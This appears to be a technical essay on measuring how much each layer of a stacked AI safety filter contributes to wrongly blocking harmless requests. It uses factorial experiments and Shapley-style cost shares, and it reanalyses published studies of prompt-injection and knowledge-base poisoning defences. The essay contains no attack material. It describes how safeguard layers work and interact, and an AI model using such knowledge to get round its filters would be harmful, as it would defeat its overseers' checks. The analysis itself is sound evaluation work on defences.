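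Live runs are necessary only where one filter changes another filter's input or behavior. A routed filter has no recorded verdict on inputs that never reached it. If an input filter blocks a question, the model writes no answer, so the log can't contain a verdict from the output filter. A filter that edits the prompt may also change the model's answer, and therefore a later filter's verdict. Two recent experiments tested layers of this kind in all eight configurations, with very different results.

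### Three layers with negative costs

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests three layers of defence for chatbots that look up documents before answering. The first screens the user's question. The second labels each part of the prompt by its origin, tells the model which parts to obey, and scans the retrieved documents. The third checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The false-positive rates below are averages over three language models.

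| Layers running | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Input screening | 5.1% |
| Prompt labelling | 1.3% |
| Output checking | 6.7% |
| Input and labelling | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 6.9% |
| Labelling and output | 7.4% |
| All three | 4.8% |

When layers are removed one at a time, each appears to reduce over-blocking. Removing input screening raises the rate from 4.8% to 7.4%, so its unique contribution is −2.6 points. The same subtraction gives −2.1 for prompt labelling and −1.0 for output checking. These contributions sum to −5.7 points, but the three layers together add 4.8, because the full system blocks 4.8% of harmless queries and a system with no layers blocks none. The rates for each layer running alone sum to 13.1, which is too high.

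The main effects are 1.8 points for input screening, 0.15 for prompt labelling and 3.4 for output checking. They add up to 5.35, and the three-way interaction of −0.55 brings the total to 4.8. Shapley shares of the same rates are similar and add up to exactly 4.8. By both measures, output checking contributes the most to over-blocking, which agrees with its single-layer rate. An operator who trusted the removal figures would have kept all three layers, believing that none of them caused any over-blocking.

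Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low rate of the full system to prompt labelling. In their account, it reduces the number of attacks that reach the output check, and the output check then catches fewer borderline harmless queries. Their own definitions and figures count against this:

- Their formula for the false-positive rate counts only harmless queries, and the described pipeline applies preset thresholds to each query. Stopping more attacks can't change the verdict on a separate, harmless query.
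- Adding prompt labelling to output checking alone raised the rate from 6.7% to 7.4%, when the explanation predicts a fall.
- The drop from 7.4% to 4.8% came from adding input screening. Prompt labelling was on in both configurations.

Prompt labelling could still lower the rate in another way, because it changes the prompt and the model may then write an answer that the output check is more likely to accept. But this can't explain the whole result either. In the published pseudocode, input screening runs first and can reject a query before the other layers run. It should still block or alter everything in the full system that it does when used alone, so the full system's rate should be at least 5.1%.

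The full system's reported block rate of 4.8% is far below what the rates for single layers and pairs would imply if each layer judged every query independently and the system blocked whenever any layer fired. Under those assumptions, input screening and output checking would both block 4.9% of queries, and prompt labelling would overlap with each of them on 0.6%. All three could then overlap on at most 0.6%, and the full system would have to block between 7.4% and 7.6%, give or take rounding.

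Sampling error is an obvious possible explanation, because the test set had only 224 harmless queries. A rate of 4.8% is about 11 of them and 7.4% is about 17, so the most striking removal figure reflects a net difference of six queries per model. The standard error of a 4.8% rate on 224 queries is about 1.4 percentage points. If the two configurations had been tested on separate samples, the 2.6-point gap would have had a standard error of about 2.3 points and would be unremarkable.

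However, the configurations were all tested on the same queries. An unlucky draw of queries could make all the rates too high or too low, but it couldn't cause fewer queries to be blocked when a blocking layer is added. That leaves changes in the model's answers, other variation between runs, or a mistake in the figures. Input screening happens before any model sees the question, so its rate should be identical for all three models. Yet no whole number of queries out of 224 gives the reported 5.1%, since 11 would be 4.9% and 12 would be 5.4%. This points to other variation between runs or a mistake in the figures.

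The negative values are therefore weak evidence that these layers help harmless users. But they are a good reason to run all eight configurations, because the four used to test removal would not have shown any sign of a problem.

### One layer with most of the cost

A factorial test of a different question-answering system gives a clearer result. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studied an assistant that answers questions about British building rules. Its retrieval layer favours passages from an approved list of documents. Its graph layer compares numbers in the system's knowledge graph with a table of official values. Its generation layer uses a language classifier to check each sentence of the answer against the cited evidence and withholds the answer unless the evidence confirms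 it.

The test included 78 questions that no attack had targeted. Each configuration answered each question three times, and the majority verdict counted. With no layers on, the assistant got 70 of the 78 right, an accuracy of 0.897. The generation layer alone cut this to 12, or 0.154. Adding the retrieval layer raised it to 25, or 0.321. The graph layer's largest negative effect, reported in an appendix, is 0.090. This must be its effect when the other two layers are on, so the full system scored about 0.231, or 18 correct answers.

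| Other layers running | Correct with generation layer off | Correct with generation layer on | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 12 | 58 |
| Retrieval | 72 | 25 | 47 |
| Graph | 68 | 14 | 54 |
| Retrieval and graph | 71 | 18 | 53 |

On these questions, accuracy is close to a pure measure of over-blocking, even though a wrong answer lowers it as much as a refusal does. With all layers on, the generation layer withheld its answer in 73% of the runs.

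The generation layer's main effect is a loss of 53 correct answers, and the loss stays between 47 and 58 whichever other layers are on. The retrieval layer adds 5.5 correct answers on average, but only 2 when it runs alone and 13 when the generation layer is the only other layer on. One plausible reason is that the generation layer can confirm an answer more easily from a cleaner set of passages. The document index contained planted text aimed at other questions, so the retrieval layer may help less in an index without it.

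He concludes that the layers interact so strongly that nobody can isolate each one's contribution, and that researchers must therefore evaluate layered defences factorially. The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion is too strong for these 78 questions. The size of the generation layer's effect varies across the four settings, but the layer causes nearly all the loss in each, so an operator can safely start repairs there.

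The graph layer is a better example of a filter whose effect depends on which other filters are running. Removing it from the full system restores 7 correct answers, which suggests a moderate loss from including it. Used alone, it loses 2 correct answers, and when added to the generation layer, it appears to save 2. Some of this variation is probably noise, since 8 of 72 items changed between batches after a restart, more than the largest difference here.

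A filter's configuration also matters, not just whether it is on or off. When He tested the retrieval layer on an index without planted text, one version left accuracy unchanged, while another, whose consistency check used a different path through the knowledge graph, lowered it by 32 points. A factorial result applies to the filters as the researcher configured them, so a new threshold or search path requires a new test.

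### Fewer runs and what they mix up

His point that a full factorial test takes little more work than testing one filter at a time holds for three filters, which need eight runs instead of four. But each further filter doubles the number of live runs, so twenty filters would need more than a million.

A fractional factorial design, which the statistician David Finney introduced in 1945, tests only a chosen subset of the configurations. Some effects are then confounded, meaning they cannot be told apart because the chosen runs always change them together. The running example splits into two halves of four runs each, and each half gives its own estimates of the main effects.

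| Configurations run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 62.5 | 57.5 | 32.5 |
| A alone, B alone, C alone, all three | 35 | 45 | 15 |
| None, A and B, A and C, B and C | 90 | 70 | 50 |

In the first half, the estimate for A is A's main effect plus the interaction of B and C, or 62.5 − 27.5 = 35. In the second half, it is the main effect minus that interaction, or 62.5 + 27.5 = 90. B's estimate is higher than A's in the first half, so an operator who ran only those four configurations would retrain the wrong classifier first. Averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the correct values. An operator can therefore start with one half and run the other if the ranking is close.

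Larger designs still confound some effects, but the confounding should do less harm. For ten filters, 32 well-chosen runs keep the main effects separate from all pairwise interactions, though some of those interactions are confounded with each other. With 128 runs, the operator can estimate all ten main effects and all 45 pairwise interactions separately. Both designs rely on interactions among three or more filters being negligible.

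Yates found this assumption reasonable for field trials, where such interactions are usually absent or smaller than the experimental error. It is less safe for overlapping filters. In an any-filter system, a request raises or lowers every effect whose filters all fire on it by the same amount. The 30 requests that set off A, B and C add 7.5 to each main effect, subtract 7.5 from each pairwise interaction and add 7.5 to the three-way interaction. If many requests set off five filters at once, they add as much to the five-way interaction as to each main effect. Interaction indices are a way to report such group effects directly.

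Any-filter systems with complete logs don't need fractional designs, because replaying the logs gives the result of every configuration without extra test runs. Fractional designs are useful for live tests of filters that affect each other, but those are also the filters whose interactions the operator knows least about. A reasonable compromise is to run the full design on the three or four layers that can influence one another, and to replay the independent filters within each layer from logs.

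### How many harmless requests a test needs

Every configuration should be tested on the same requests. Field experimenters try to compare treatments on neighbouring plots because soil varies across a field, and the variation can obscure the effect of a fertiliser. The statistician John Wishart advised against complex experiments partly because more combinations require larger blocks of land, which are less uniform. Yates estimated that a factorial design on 54 plots would still measure main effects 50% more efficiently than three separate experiments. Filter tests can avoid the problem because the same request can go through every configuration.

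Measuring every combination on the same requests makes the comparisons much more precise. In the running example, removing A lowers the number of wrong blocks from 160 to 120. If the operator had measured the two totals on separate samples of 10,000 requests, the difference of 40 would have had a standard error of about 17. On the same 10,000 requests, the difference is the number of requests on which A alone fires, and its standard error is about 6. To get the same precision from separate samples, the operator would need samples about seven times as large.

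The usual test for such paired results is McNemar's test, which He used in its exact form. It uses only the inputs whose outcome changed between the two configurations. It counts the changes in each direction and computes the probability of a split at least that uneven if each change were a coin toss. Five changes in one direction and none in the other give a one-sided probability of 1/32, or about 0.03, and four give about 0.06. This is consistent with He's report that a paired test on 72 items needs a net gain of at least five to reach significance.

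The rates published by Ahmed and colleagues don't give enough information to apply the same test. A net difference of six queries could mean that six changed in one direction and none in the other, which gives a two-sided probability of 0.03, or that eight changed in one direction and two in the other, which gives 0.11. Researchers who run a factorial test should therefore publish the verdict on each input along with the totals.

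Detecting small effects requires large test sets. If removing a filter would release 1% of harmless requests, the operator should expect about two changes in 224 requests, too few for any statistical test. About 800 requests give a 90% chance of seeing at least five changes. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 requests.

A measured zero also has a margin of error. The keyword list was never the only filter to block a request in the sample of 10,000, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. In a sample of 224, a zero would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.3%, which is higher than the 1.1% rate at which the cybersecurity classifier fires on harmless requests.

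## Dividing the cost with the Shapley value

Unlike the main effects, the Shapley value always divides the total number of wrong blocks exactly. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to work out what taking part in a game is worth to each player. *The Shapley Value* (2007), a textbook chapter, quotes his reasoning that game theory assumes players can value any prospect they face, including having to play a game, and that "the possibility of evaluating the game is therefore of critical importance."

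Shapley's theory covers cooperative games, which are described only by what each possible group of players can achieve together. It applies to filters even though they don't bargain or choose, because it needs only a list of players and a function v that assigns a number to every group. Here the players are filters, a group is a configuration, and v(S) is the number of harmless requests that configuration S blocks, so a larger share is worse.

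Giving each player a share equal to what the full group would lose without it doesn't always work. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of a game in which the full group earns 1 and every smaller group earns nothing. Each player's share would then be 1, and the shares would add up to more than the group earns.

### The axioms and the formula

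Shapley wrote down conditions that a division should meet and proved that only one division meets them. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, gives his three original axioms. Later authors usually split the first in two, which makes four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), which is 160 in the running example.
- Null player: a filter that adds no wrong blocks to any configuration has a share of zero.
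- Symmetry: two filters that add the same number of wrong blocks to every configuration of the others have equal shares.
- Additivity: the shares for Monday's requests plus the shares for Tuesday's equal the shares for both days together.

With n filters, and |S| for the number of filters in S, the only rule that satisfies all four is

Shapley share of i = sum over every S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

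The fraction is the probability that exactly the filters in S come before i when someone switches all the filters on in a random order. A filter's Shapley share is therefore its added cost averaged over every order. For three filters, the fraction is 1/3 when no other filter is on, 1/6 for each single other filter, and 1/3 when both others are on. The biology classifier (A) adds 100, 50, 60 and 40 wrong blocks in those four settings, so its share is 100/3 + 50/6 + 60/6 + 40/3 = 65. Listing the six orders gives the same result:

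| Order of switching on | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 110 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 65 | 60 | 35 |

Each row adds up to 160 and shows the first-to-fire credit for that order. The Shapley value averages over all the orders, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of one.

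*The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the axioms are independent, so if one is dropped, several rules satisfy the rest. Anyone who rejects the shares of 65, 60 and 35 has to reject at least one axiom. Additivity looks the least like a principle of fairness, but it is easy to accept for over-blocking because a wrong block on one request is a separate event from a wrong block on another.

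### Equal parts of each wrong block

In an any-filter system the formula reduces to something much simpler. Take one harmless request x, and let k(x) be the number of filters that fire on it. The filters that don't fire add nothing to any configuration, so by the null player axiom they pay nothing for this block. The filters that do fire are interchangeable, because any one of them is enough, so by symmetry they pay the same. By efficiency their payments add up to 1, so each pays 1/k(x). Additivity then allows the operator to sum over all requests:

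Shapley share of i = sum of 1/k(x) over the harmless requests x on which i fires

Averaging over random orders gives the same answer, because whichever of the k(x) filters comes on first adds the block, and each is equally likely to be first.

| Firing pattern | Requests | Charged to A | Charged to B | Charged to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| B only | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| A and B | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
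| A and C | 10 | 5 | – | 5 |
| B and C | 40 | – | 20 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 65 | 60 | 35 |

An operator with complete firing patterns can compute this in one pass over the log, however many filters there are. The same argument works if some wrong blocks matter more than others. If the operator counts a nurse's blocked question as five ordinary blocks, the operator divides 5 instead of 1 among the filters that fired on it.

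Dubey (2018), in *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, starts from the equal split and arrives at the Shapley value. Each player has to use a fixed set of facilities, and each facility has a cost that doesn't depend on how many players use it. If filters are the players and the requests they fire on are the facilities, this is the cost function of an any-filter system. Dubey asked people who knew no game theory, including high-school students, fashion designers and politicians, how to divide the total. All of them split each facility's cost equally among its users. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the rule is easy to explain to a team that has just received its share.

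### Museum passes

Museums that share a pass have the same problem. A visitor pays once and goes to several museums, which then have to divide the money. Ginsburgh and Zang (2003) proved in *The Museum Pass Game and its Value* that the Shapley value divides the income from each pass equally among the museums its holder visited.

Their function V(K) counts the pass holders who visited only museums in the group K, whereas the function for filters counts the requests blocked by at least one filter in the group. If 160 pass holders had the visiting patterns of the running example, museum A alone would account for 40 of them, but filter A alone blocks 100 requests. The Shapley value divides the total the same way in both cases. When museums join the scheme in random order, a pass holder starts to count when the last museum on that person's list joins, while a request starts to count as blocked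 when the first of its firing filters comes on. Each of the k museums or filters is as likely to be last as to be first.

Ginsburgh and Zang also explain why a museum's share shouldn't simply be proportional to its visits. If someone buys a pass and visits one museum, a proportional rule usually spreads part of the new income over all the others. Applied to the filters, the proportional rule scales their own counts of 100, 110 and 80 down to a total of 160, giving shares of about 55, 61 and 44. Suppose the biology classifier alone fires on ten more harmless requests. Under the proportional rule, the keyword list's share rises from 44.1 to 45.3, although it didn't fire on any of them. Under equal splitting, the biology classifier's share rises from 65 to 75 and the other two stay the same.

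A published reply, *"The Museum Pass Game and its Value" Revisited*, argues for treating the pass as a bankruptcy problem, in which several creditors claim more than an estate contains. For filters, the own counts could be treated as claims totaling 290 against an estate of 160, and the proportional rule is one way to settle them. An operator who has only the own counts can't do much better, but one who has complete firing patterns has little reason to ignore which requests triggered more than one filter.

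### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility agrees with the Shapley value on any-filter systems, because each of the k filters that fire on a request has degree 1/k. Summing each filter's degrees over all the harmless requests gives 65, 60 and 35 again.

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value differ when the system doesn't let every filter finish. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. By analogy, if a keyword list blocks a request and the software cancels a classifier that was about to block it too, the list's degree is 1/2 and the classifier's is 0, which leaves half the block unassigned. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each if the operator defines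 v by what the filters would do in each configuration.

The two measures also differ on votes. In the 11–0 election, the voters' degrees of responsibility add up to more than 1, while their Shapley shares are 1/11 each. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds a case in which one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another controls 3. The large block decides the result alone, so its Shapley share is 1 and the small block's is 0. But the small block has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because it would become critical if the other voter split the large block 4–4. The same disagreement can arise in a points system where a classifier contributes 8 points, a rule contributes 3, and the threshold is 6. The rule has some responsibility if the classifier might have scored the request at 4, but none if the classifier can only be on or off.

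### Filters that add up points

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the value to voting in 1954. A voter's score on their index is the fraction of orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. In a points system, the rules are the voters and the threshold is the number of votes needed to win.

Suppose a harmless request matches a 3-point rule and two 2-point rules, and the blocking threshold is 5 points. The 3-point rule triggers the block whenever it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders in which the rules can be added. Each 2-point rule triggers it only when the 3-point rule comes first and it comes second, which happens in one order. The Shapley shares are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

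| Measure | 3-point rule | First 2-point rule | Second 2-point rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to points | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Removal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The 3-point rule has four times the share of a 2-point rule because the two 2-point rules total only 4 points, which isn't enough to block an input without it. The shares depend on the threshold as well as the points. If the threshold were 4, any two of the three rules would be enough to block, and each rule's share would be 1/3.

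The index corrects both errors of removal. It attributes 1/2 of the block to each rule in the 3-and-2 pair, where removal counts the same block twice. It attributes 1/4 to each of the four 2-point rules, where removal attributes nothing to any of them. For a whole log, the operator calculates the shares for each blocked request from the rules that matched it, then adds up each rule's shares.

### What a negative share means

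In an any-filter system, no share can be negative, because adding a filter never releases a request. But one share is slightly negative in the three-layer chatbot defence that Ahmed and colleagues tested in all eight configurations. Applied to their published false-positive rates, the formula gives 1.62 percentage points for input screening, −0.03 for prompt labelling and 3.22 for output checking. These add up to the 4.8% of harmless queries that the full system blocks or alters.

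Prompt labelling adds 1.3 points when it comes first, adds 0.7 when it comes second, after either of the other layers, and subtracts 2.1 when it comes last. It takes each position in two of the six orders, so its average is (2 × 1.3 + 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 2.1) / 6 ≈ −0.03. A negative share means that, on average over the orders, switching the layer on lowers the number of wrong blocks. The other two layers' shares therefore add up to slightly more than the total.

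By Dubey's theorem, every cooperative game can be represented as a set of shared facilities, provided that some may have negative costs, and splitting each facility's cost equally among its users gives the Shapley value. For Ahmed and colleagues' rates, this representation has input screening firing alone on −2.6% of harmless queries, prompt labelling alone on −2.1%, output checking alone on −1.0%, and all three together on −2.2%. No log can contain negative frequencies, so an operator who reconstructs firing patterns from block rates and gets negative numbers knows that the filters influence one another or that the measurements are wrong.

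On average, prompt labelling probably adds almost nothing to over-blocking. Its share is −0.03 points, but the minus sign isn't meaningful. One query in 224 is 0.45 points, and rounding the published rates to one decimal place could flip the sign by itself. If the full system had blocked 5.1%, the lowest rate consistent with the pseudocode's description of input screening, the share would be +0.07 points.

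### The Banzhaf value

The main effect of prompt labelling in the same data is +0.15, so the two methods give different signs. Both average the effect of prompt labelling over the four configurations of the other two layers, but with different weights. The main effect gives each configuration a weight of 1/4, while the Shapley value gives 1/3 to the one with both layers on, where prompt labelling lowers the rate.

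Game theorists call the equally weighted average the Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who proposed it in the 1960s as a measure of voting power. It equals the factorial main effect. It satisfies the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms but not efficiency, which is why the main effects of 62.5, 57.5 and 32.5 add up to 152.5. In a points system, the shares of a single block can also total more than 1, as with the rules worth 3, 2 and 2 points, whose shares of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 5/4.

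In an any-filter system, the measures differ only in how much they charge a filter for a request on which k filters fire.

| Filters firing on the request | Own count | Unique cost | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/512 | 1/10 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical when no more than two filters ever fire on the same request. In the running example, they differ only on the 30 requests that set off all three filters, which account for each filter's extra 2.5.

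Scaling up the Banzhaf values so that they add up to 160 gives 65.6, 60.3 and 34.1, close to the Shapley shares. But the scaling breaks additivity. Ten more requests that set off only the biology classifier would slightly lower the charges of the other two filters, for no reason their teams could understand. Whether an operator needs figures that add up to the total is a separate question.

### Thirty-five wrong blocks for a filter nobody would miss

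The keyword list has a share of 35, although removing it would release no harmless request. That looks like a mistake to an engineer deciding what to delete. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) raises this objection for collections of AI models. If two models are identical and either alone achieves a score of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, even though removing either one would leave the score at 1. The paper concludes that the Shapley value is a way to share rewards and can't detect redundancy. In a simulation with a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist, the Shapley value gave the clone high credit and the specialist little.

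You's alternative measures how much of a model's behaviour the best fixed mixture of the other models fails to reproduce. The clone scored almost zero and the specialist scored highest. For filters, though, this isn't quite the right test of redundancy either. No fixed mixture of the two classifiers reproduces the keyword list's verdicts, since the list doesn't fire on 60 requests that each set off a single classifier. By You's measure the list is therefore somewhat unique. But it is redundant on harmless traffic, as its unique cost of zero shows, only because the system blocks whenever any filter fires.

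The objection is right that a filter's Shapley share doesn't predict how many requests switching the filter off would release, but the share isn't meant as a forecast. If the operator deletes the keyword list, its share of 35 wrong blocks passes to the other filters. The biology classifier's share rises from 65 to 75 and the cybersecurity classifier's from 60 to 85, and all the wrongly blocked requests stay blocked. Shares don't predict the effect of larger changes either. The cybersecurity classifier and the keyword list have a combined share of 95, but switching both off would release only 60 requests, because the biology classifier also fires on the rest.

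The 35 shows that the list takes part in wrong blocks, though never alone. A zero would hide this from the team that maintains the list. Reporting the unique cost next to the share (40 and 65 for A, 20 and 60 for B, 0 and 35 for C) answers most of the objection and needs no extra data, because both come from the same log.

### Splitting and merging filters

A more serious weakness is that the shares depend on what counts as one filter. Suppose the biology team deploys its classifier, A, as two identical filters. The system blocks the same requests as before. But on the 20 requests that set off A and B, two of the three filters firing now belong to the biology team, so it is assigned 2/3 of each block instead of 1/2. On the 30 requests that set off every filter, it is assigned 1/2 instead of 1/3. Its total share rises from 65 to 75, while B's falls to about 54 and C's to about 31.

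Nobody would deploy an exact copy, but shares shift in the same way when the same rules are counted as more filters. A list of 500 keywords can count as one filter or as 500. If a request about a virus payload sets off the biology classifier and three listed words, the classifier is assigned half the blame when the list is one filter and a quarter when each word is its own filter. If the company judges teams by their shares, rule-writers can lower theirs by merging overlapping rules into one large filter, even though this unblocks no harmless requests and makes the logs less informative.

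The Banzhaf value handles this only partly. Two copies of the biology classifier have a combined Banzhaf value of 62.5, the same as the original, but three copies have a combined value of only 46.9. Under this measure, a team can therefore lower its total by running three copies of its filter.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, is a better remedy. It divides the total among groups of players as if each group were one player, then divides each group's part among its members. For filters, the natural groups are the teams that own them. In an any-filter system, each wrong block is split equally among the teams with at least one filter firing, and each team's part is split equally among its filters that fired. The two biology copies are then assigned 32.5 each, and the team's total returns to 65 however many copies it runs.

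The result now depends on what counts as one team. If a single team owned both the cybersecurity classifier and the keyword list, its Owen share would be 90, compared with a combined 95 for two separate owners, and the biology team's share would rise from 65 to 70. Reorganisations are rarer than rule edits and harder to arrange for the sake of a metric, so the Owen value is probably still the safer basis for comparing teams. The operator should decide on the groups before computing any shares.

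### Confident and hesitant filters

Equal splitting ignores each filter's confidence. It assigns a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 the same share of a wrongly blocked request whether the classifier scored that request at 0.51 or 0.99. This seems harsh when the score barely passed the threshold.

In an any-filter system, however, the hesitant verdict was enough to block the request, just as the confident one was, and the user saw the same error message. The scores also may not be comparable, because 0.9 from one classifier can mean something different from 0.9 from another, and a keyword list has no score. An operator who still wants to use confidence can divide each wrong block in proportion to weights, as Ginsburgh and Zang suggest for museums, where weights could reflect, for instance, the size and importance of a collection. Giving the biology classifier a weight of 2 and the others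 a weight of 1 would raise its share to 75, exactly as adding a second copy does. The operator would then have to justify the choice of weights.

A filter's confidence is more useful for planning the repair. If a filter scores a harmless request at 0.51, raising the threshold slightly stops it from firing, but a score of 0.99 probably calls for new training data. Two classifiers with equal shares can therefore take very different amounts of work to fix.

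### Averages over systems that nobody runs

Like removal, the Shapley value depends on hypothetical configurations, and Jiang and colleagues object to this. To find v(S) for a team of language-model agents, a researcher has to rerun the team without some of its members. This takes a lot of computation, and a missing agent changes what the later ones read, so the score reflects a conversation that didn't happen in the original run. They add that knowing which agents are present isn't enough to determine the result, because the same agents can produce different results in a different order.

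The objection is weak for any-filter systems because the equal split needs only the verdicts the filters actually gave. Dubey stresses that the split follows from who uses which facility, without considering any groups of players. However, the filters must all have judged the same requests. You proves that when each model has been observed only on its own traffic, no amount of logging can reveal in general whether a model is redundant. An operator can't compute equal splits from such logs either.

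The objection holds where layers do influence one another, though it applies somewhat less to the Shapley value than to the main effect. With ten filters, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/10 to the comparison between the current system and the system without filter i, while the main effect gives it 1/512. The other nine-tenths of the Shapley value's weight still falls on comparisons between systems with fewer filters than the current one.

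Jiang and colleagues work out the contributions from a single run. A language model traces which agents supplied the content behind each scored part of the answer, and the method splits the credit for jointly supplied content equally. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than scoring every combination, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with the exact ones. The tracing depends on the model's judgement, and they don't claim there is one correct trace. For independent filters, the firing patterns show which filters contributed, so no such judgement is needed.

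### Sampling orders and sampling requests

When layers influence one another and there are too many to test every combination live, the usual shortcut is to draw random orders, switch the layers on one at a time in each order, and average what each layer adds. A hundred orders of twenty layers take about 1,900 runs. The estimates still add up exactly to the total, because the layers' additions within each order sum to that total.

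An operator needs more orders when the over-blocking a filter adds varies more from one order to another. For the biology classifier, that amount ranges from 40 to 100 with a standard deviation of about 26, so a hundred random orders would estimate its share of 65 with a standard error of 2.6. Pairing each order with its reverse works better, because a filter that comes early in one comes late in the other, and a large addition tends to offset a small one. Fifty such pairs take as many runs as a hundred separate orders but reduce the standard error to 1.0. This gain isn't guaranteed for layers that reduce each other's over-blocking, since they may not show the same pattern.

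Exact shares still have a margin of error because the requests are a sample. With 10,000 harmless requests, the biology classifier's share of 65 has a standard error of about 7. Its lead over the cybersecurity classifier is 5, with a standard error of 8.5, so another sample could easily reverse their order. The gap of 25 between the cybersecurity classifier and the keyword list is nearly five times its standard error. An operator could safely conclude that the keyword list has the smallest share, but would need many more requests to tell which classifier has the largest.

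## Reporting the overlap separately with interaction indices

Systems whose filters overlap to very different degrees can have the same Shapley shares. Suppose a second service also blocks 160 harmless requests, but its filters never overlap. Filter A blocks 65 requests, B blocks 60 and C blocks 35, so these are also their Shapley shares, as in the running example. Repairing one filter in the second service releases every request in that filter's share, whereas in the running example 100 of the 160 requests stay blocked whichever single filter the operator repairs.

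One option is to report the filters' shared over-blocking on its own line instead of dividing it among them. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *shapiq*, a paper on software for such calculations, because the Shapley value gives no insight into synergies or redundancies between the members of a group. An interaction index assigns the group a number for the part of the over-blocking that is attributable to its members jointly rather than individually.

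### Harsanyi dividends

The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced the simplest such number, the dividend, in 1959. A group's dividend is what remains of its cost after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. Filters A and B block 160 harmless requests together, 100 and 110 alone, so their joint dividend is 160 − 100 − 110 = −50. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, give the general formula:

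dividend of S = sum over every group T inside S, including S itself, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For the running example, the dividends are 100 for A, 110 for B, 80 for C, −50 for A and B, −40 for A and C, −70 for B and C, and +30 for all three. They add up to 160. Unlike the other indices, dividends also give the over-blocking of every smaller configuration by addition. With only B and C running, for example, the over-blocking is 110 + 80 − 70 = 120.

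In an any-filter system, the size of a group's dividend is the number of harmless requests on which all its members fire, whatever the other filters do. For example, A and B both fire on 20 + 30 = 50 requests, so their dividend has size 50. The sign is negative for pairs, positive for groups of three, and continues to alternate as group size increases. The signs alternate because this is the usual method for counting overlapping sets. Adding the filters' own counts counts shared requests more than once, subtracting the pairs removes too much where three filters fire, and adding the group of three corrects that.

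The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the group's members. A's share is 100 − 25 − 20 + 10 = 65. An operator who thinks joint over-blocking shouldn't be assigned to individual filters can skip the split and report the −50 and −40 as they are.

### The Shapley interaction index

The dividend of A and B describes a system with no other filters. If C is always on, A and B overlap less in what they add, because C already blocks some of the requests they share. The same comparison then gives 160 − 140 − 120 + 80 = −20 instead of −50. The Shapley interaction index averages over both situations:

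interaction of i and j = sum over every S without i or j of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)]

With three filters, both situations have a weight of ½, so the interaction is −35 for A and B, −25 for A and C, and −55 for B and C. These values are twice the factorial interactions because the latter include Yates's factor of ½. But with four or more filters, the two measures weight configurations differently.

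Grabisch and colleagues credit Murofushi and Soneda with the index for pairs and Grabisch with its extension to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens later supplied the axioms. A recursive axiom sets this index apart. It requires the interaction of two filters to equal the first filter's Shapley share when the second is always on, minus its share when the second is always off. B's share is 30 with the keyword list always on and 85 with it always off, so their interaction is 30 − 85 = −55.

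The index is best read as a supplement to the Shapley shares, because it doesn't break down the total. The shares already add up to 160, and including the index values for the pairs (−115) and the group of three (+30) would bring the sum to 75.

### What one request adds to each pair

In an any-filter system, a request that triggers k filters adds −1/(k − 1) to the interaction of each pair of those filters. To see why, let i and j be two of the k filters, and let S be the set of other filters already on.

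- If S contains another filter that fires on the request, the system blocks it with or without i and j. The second bracket in the formula is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.
- If S contains no such filter, the last term is 0 and the bracket is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The contribution therefore depends on how often S contains no firing filter. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, point out that the formula's weights match a random process in which i and j enter together as one filter, all the filters enter in random order, and S is the set that enters before the pair. The pair and the other k − 2 firing filters make k − 1 items, each equally likely to come first among them. S therefore contains no firing filter with probability 1/(k − 1), which gives the result. A filter that doesn't fire changes nothing, so pairs that include one get zero.

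For A and B, each of the 20 requests that set off only those two filters adds −1, and each of the 30 that set off all three adds −½, for a total of −35.

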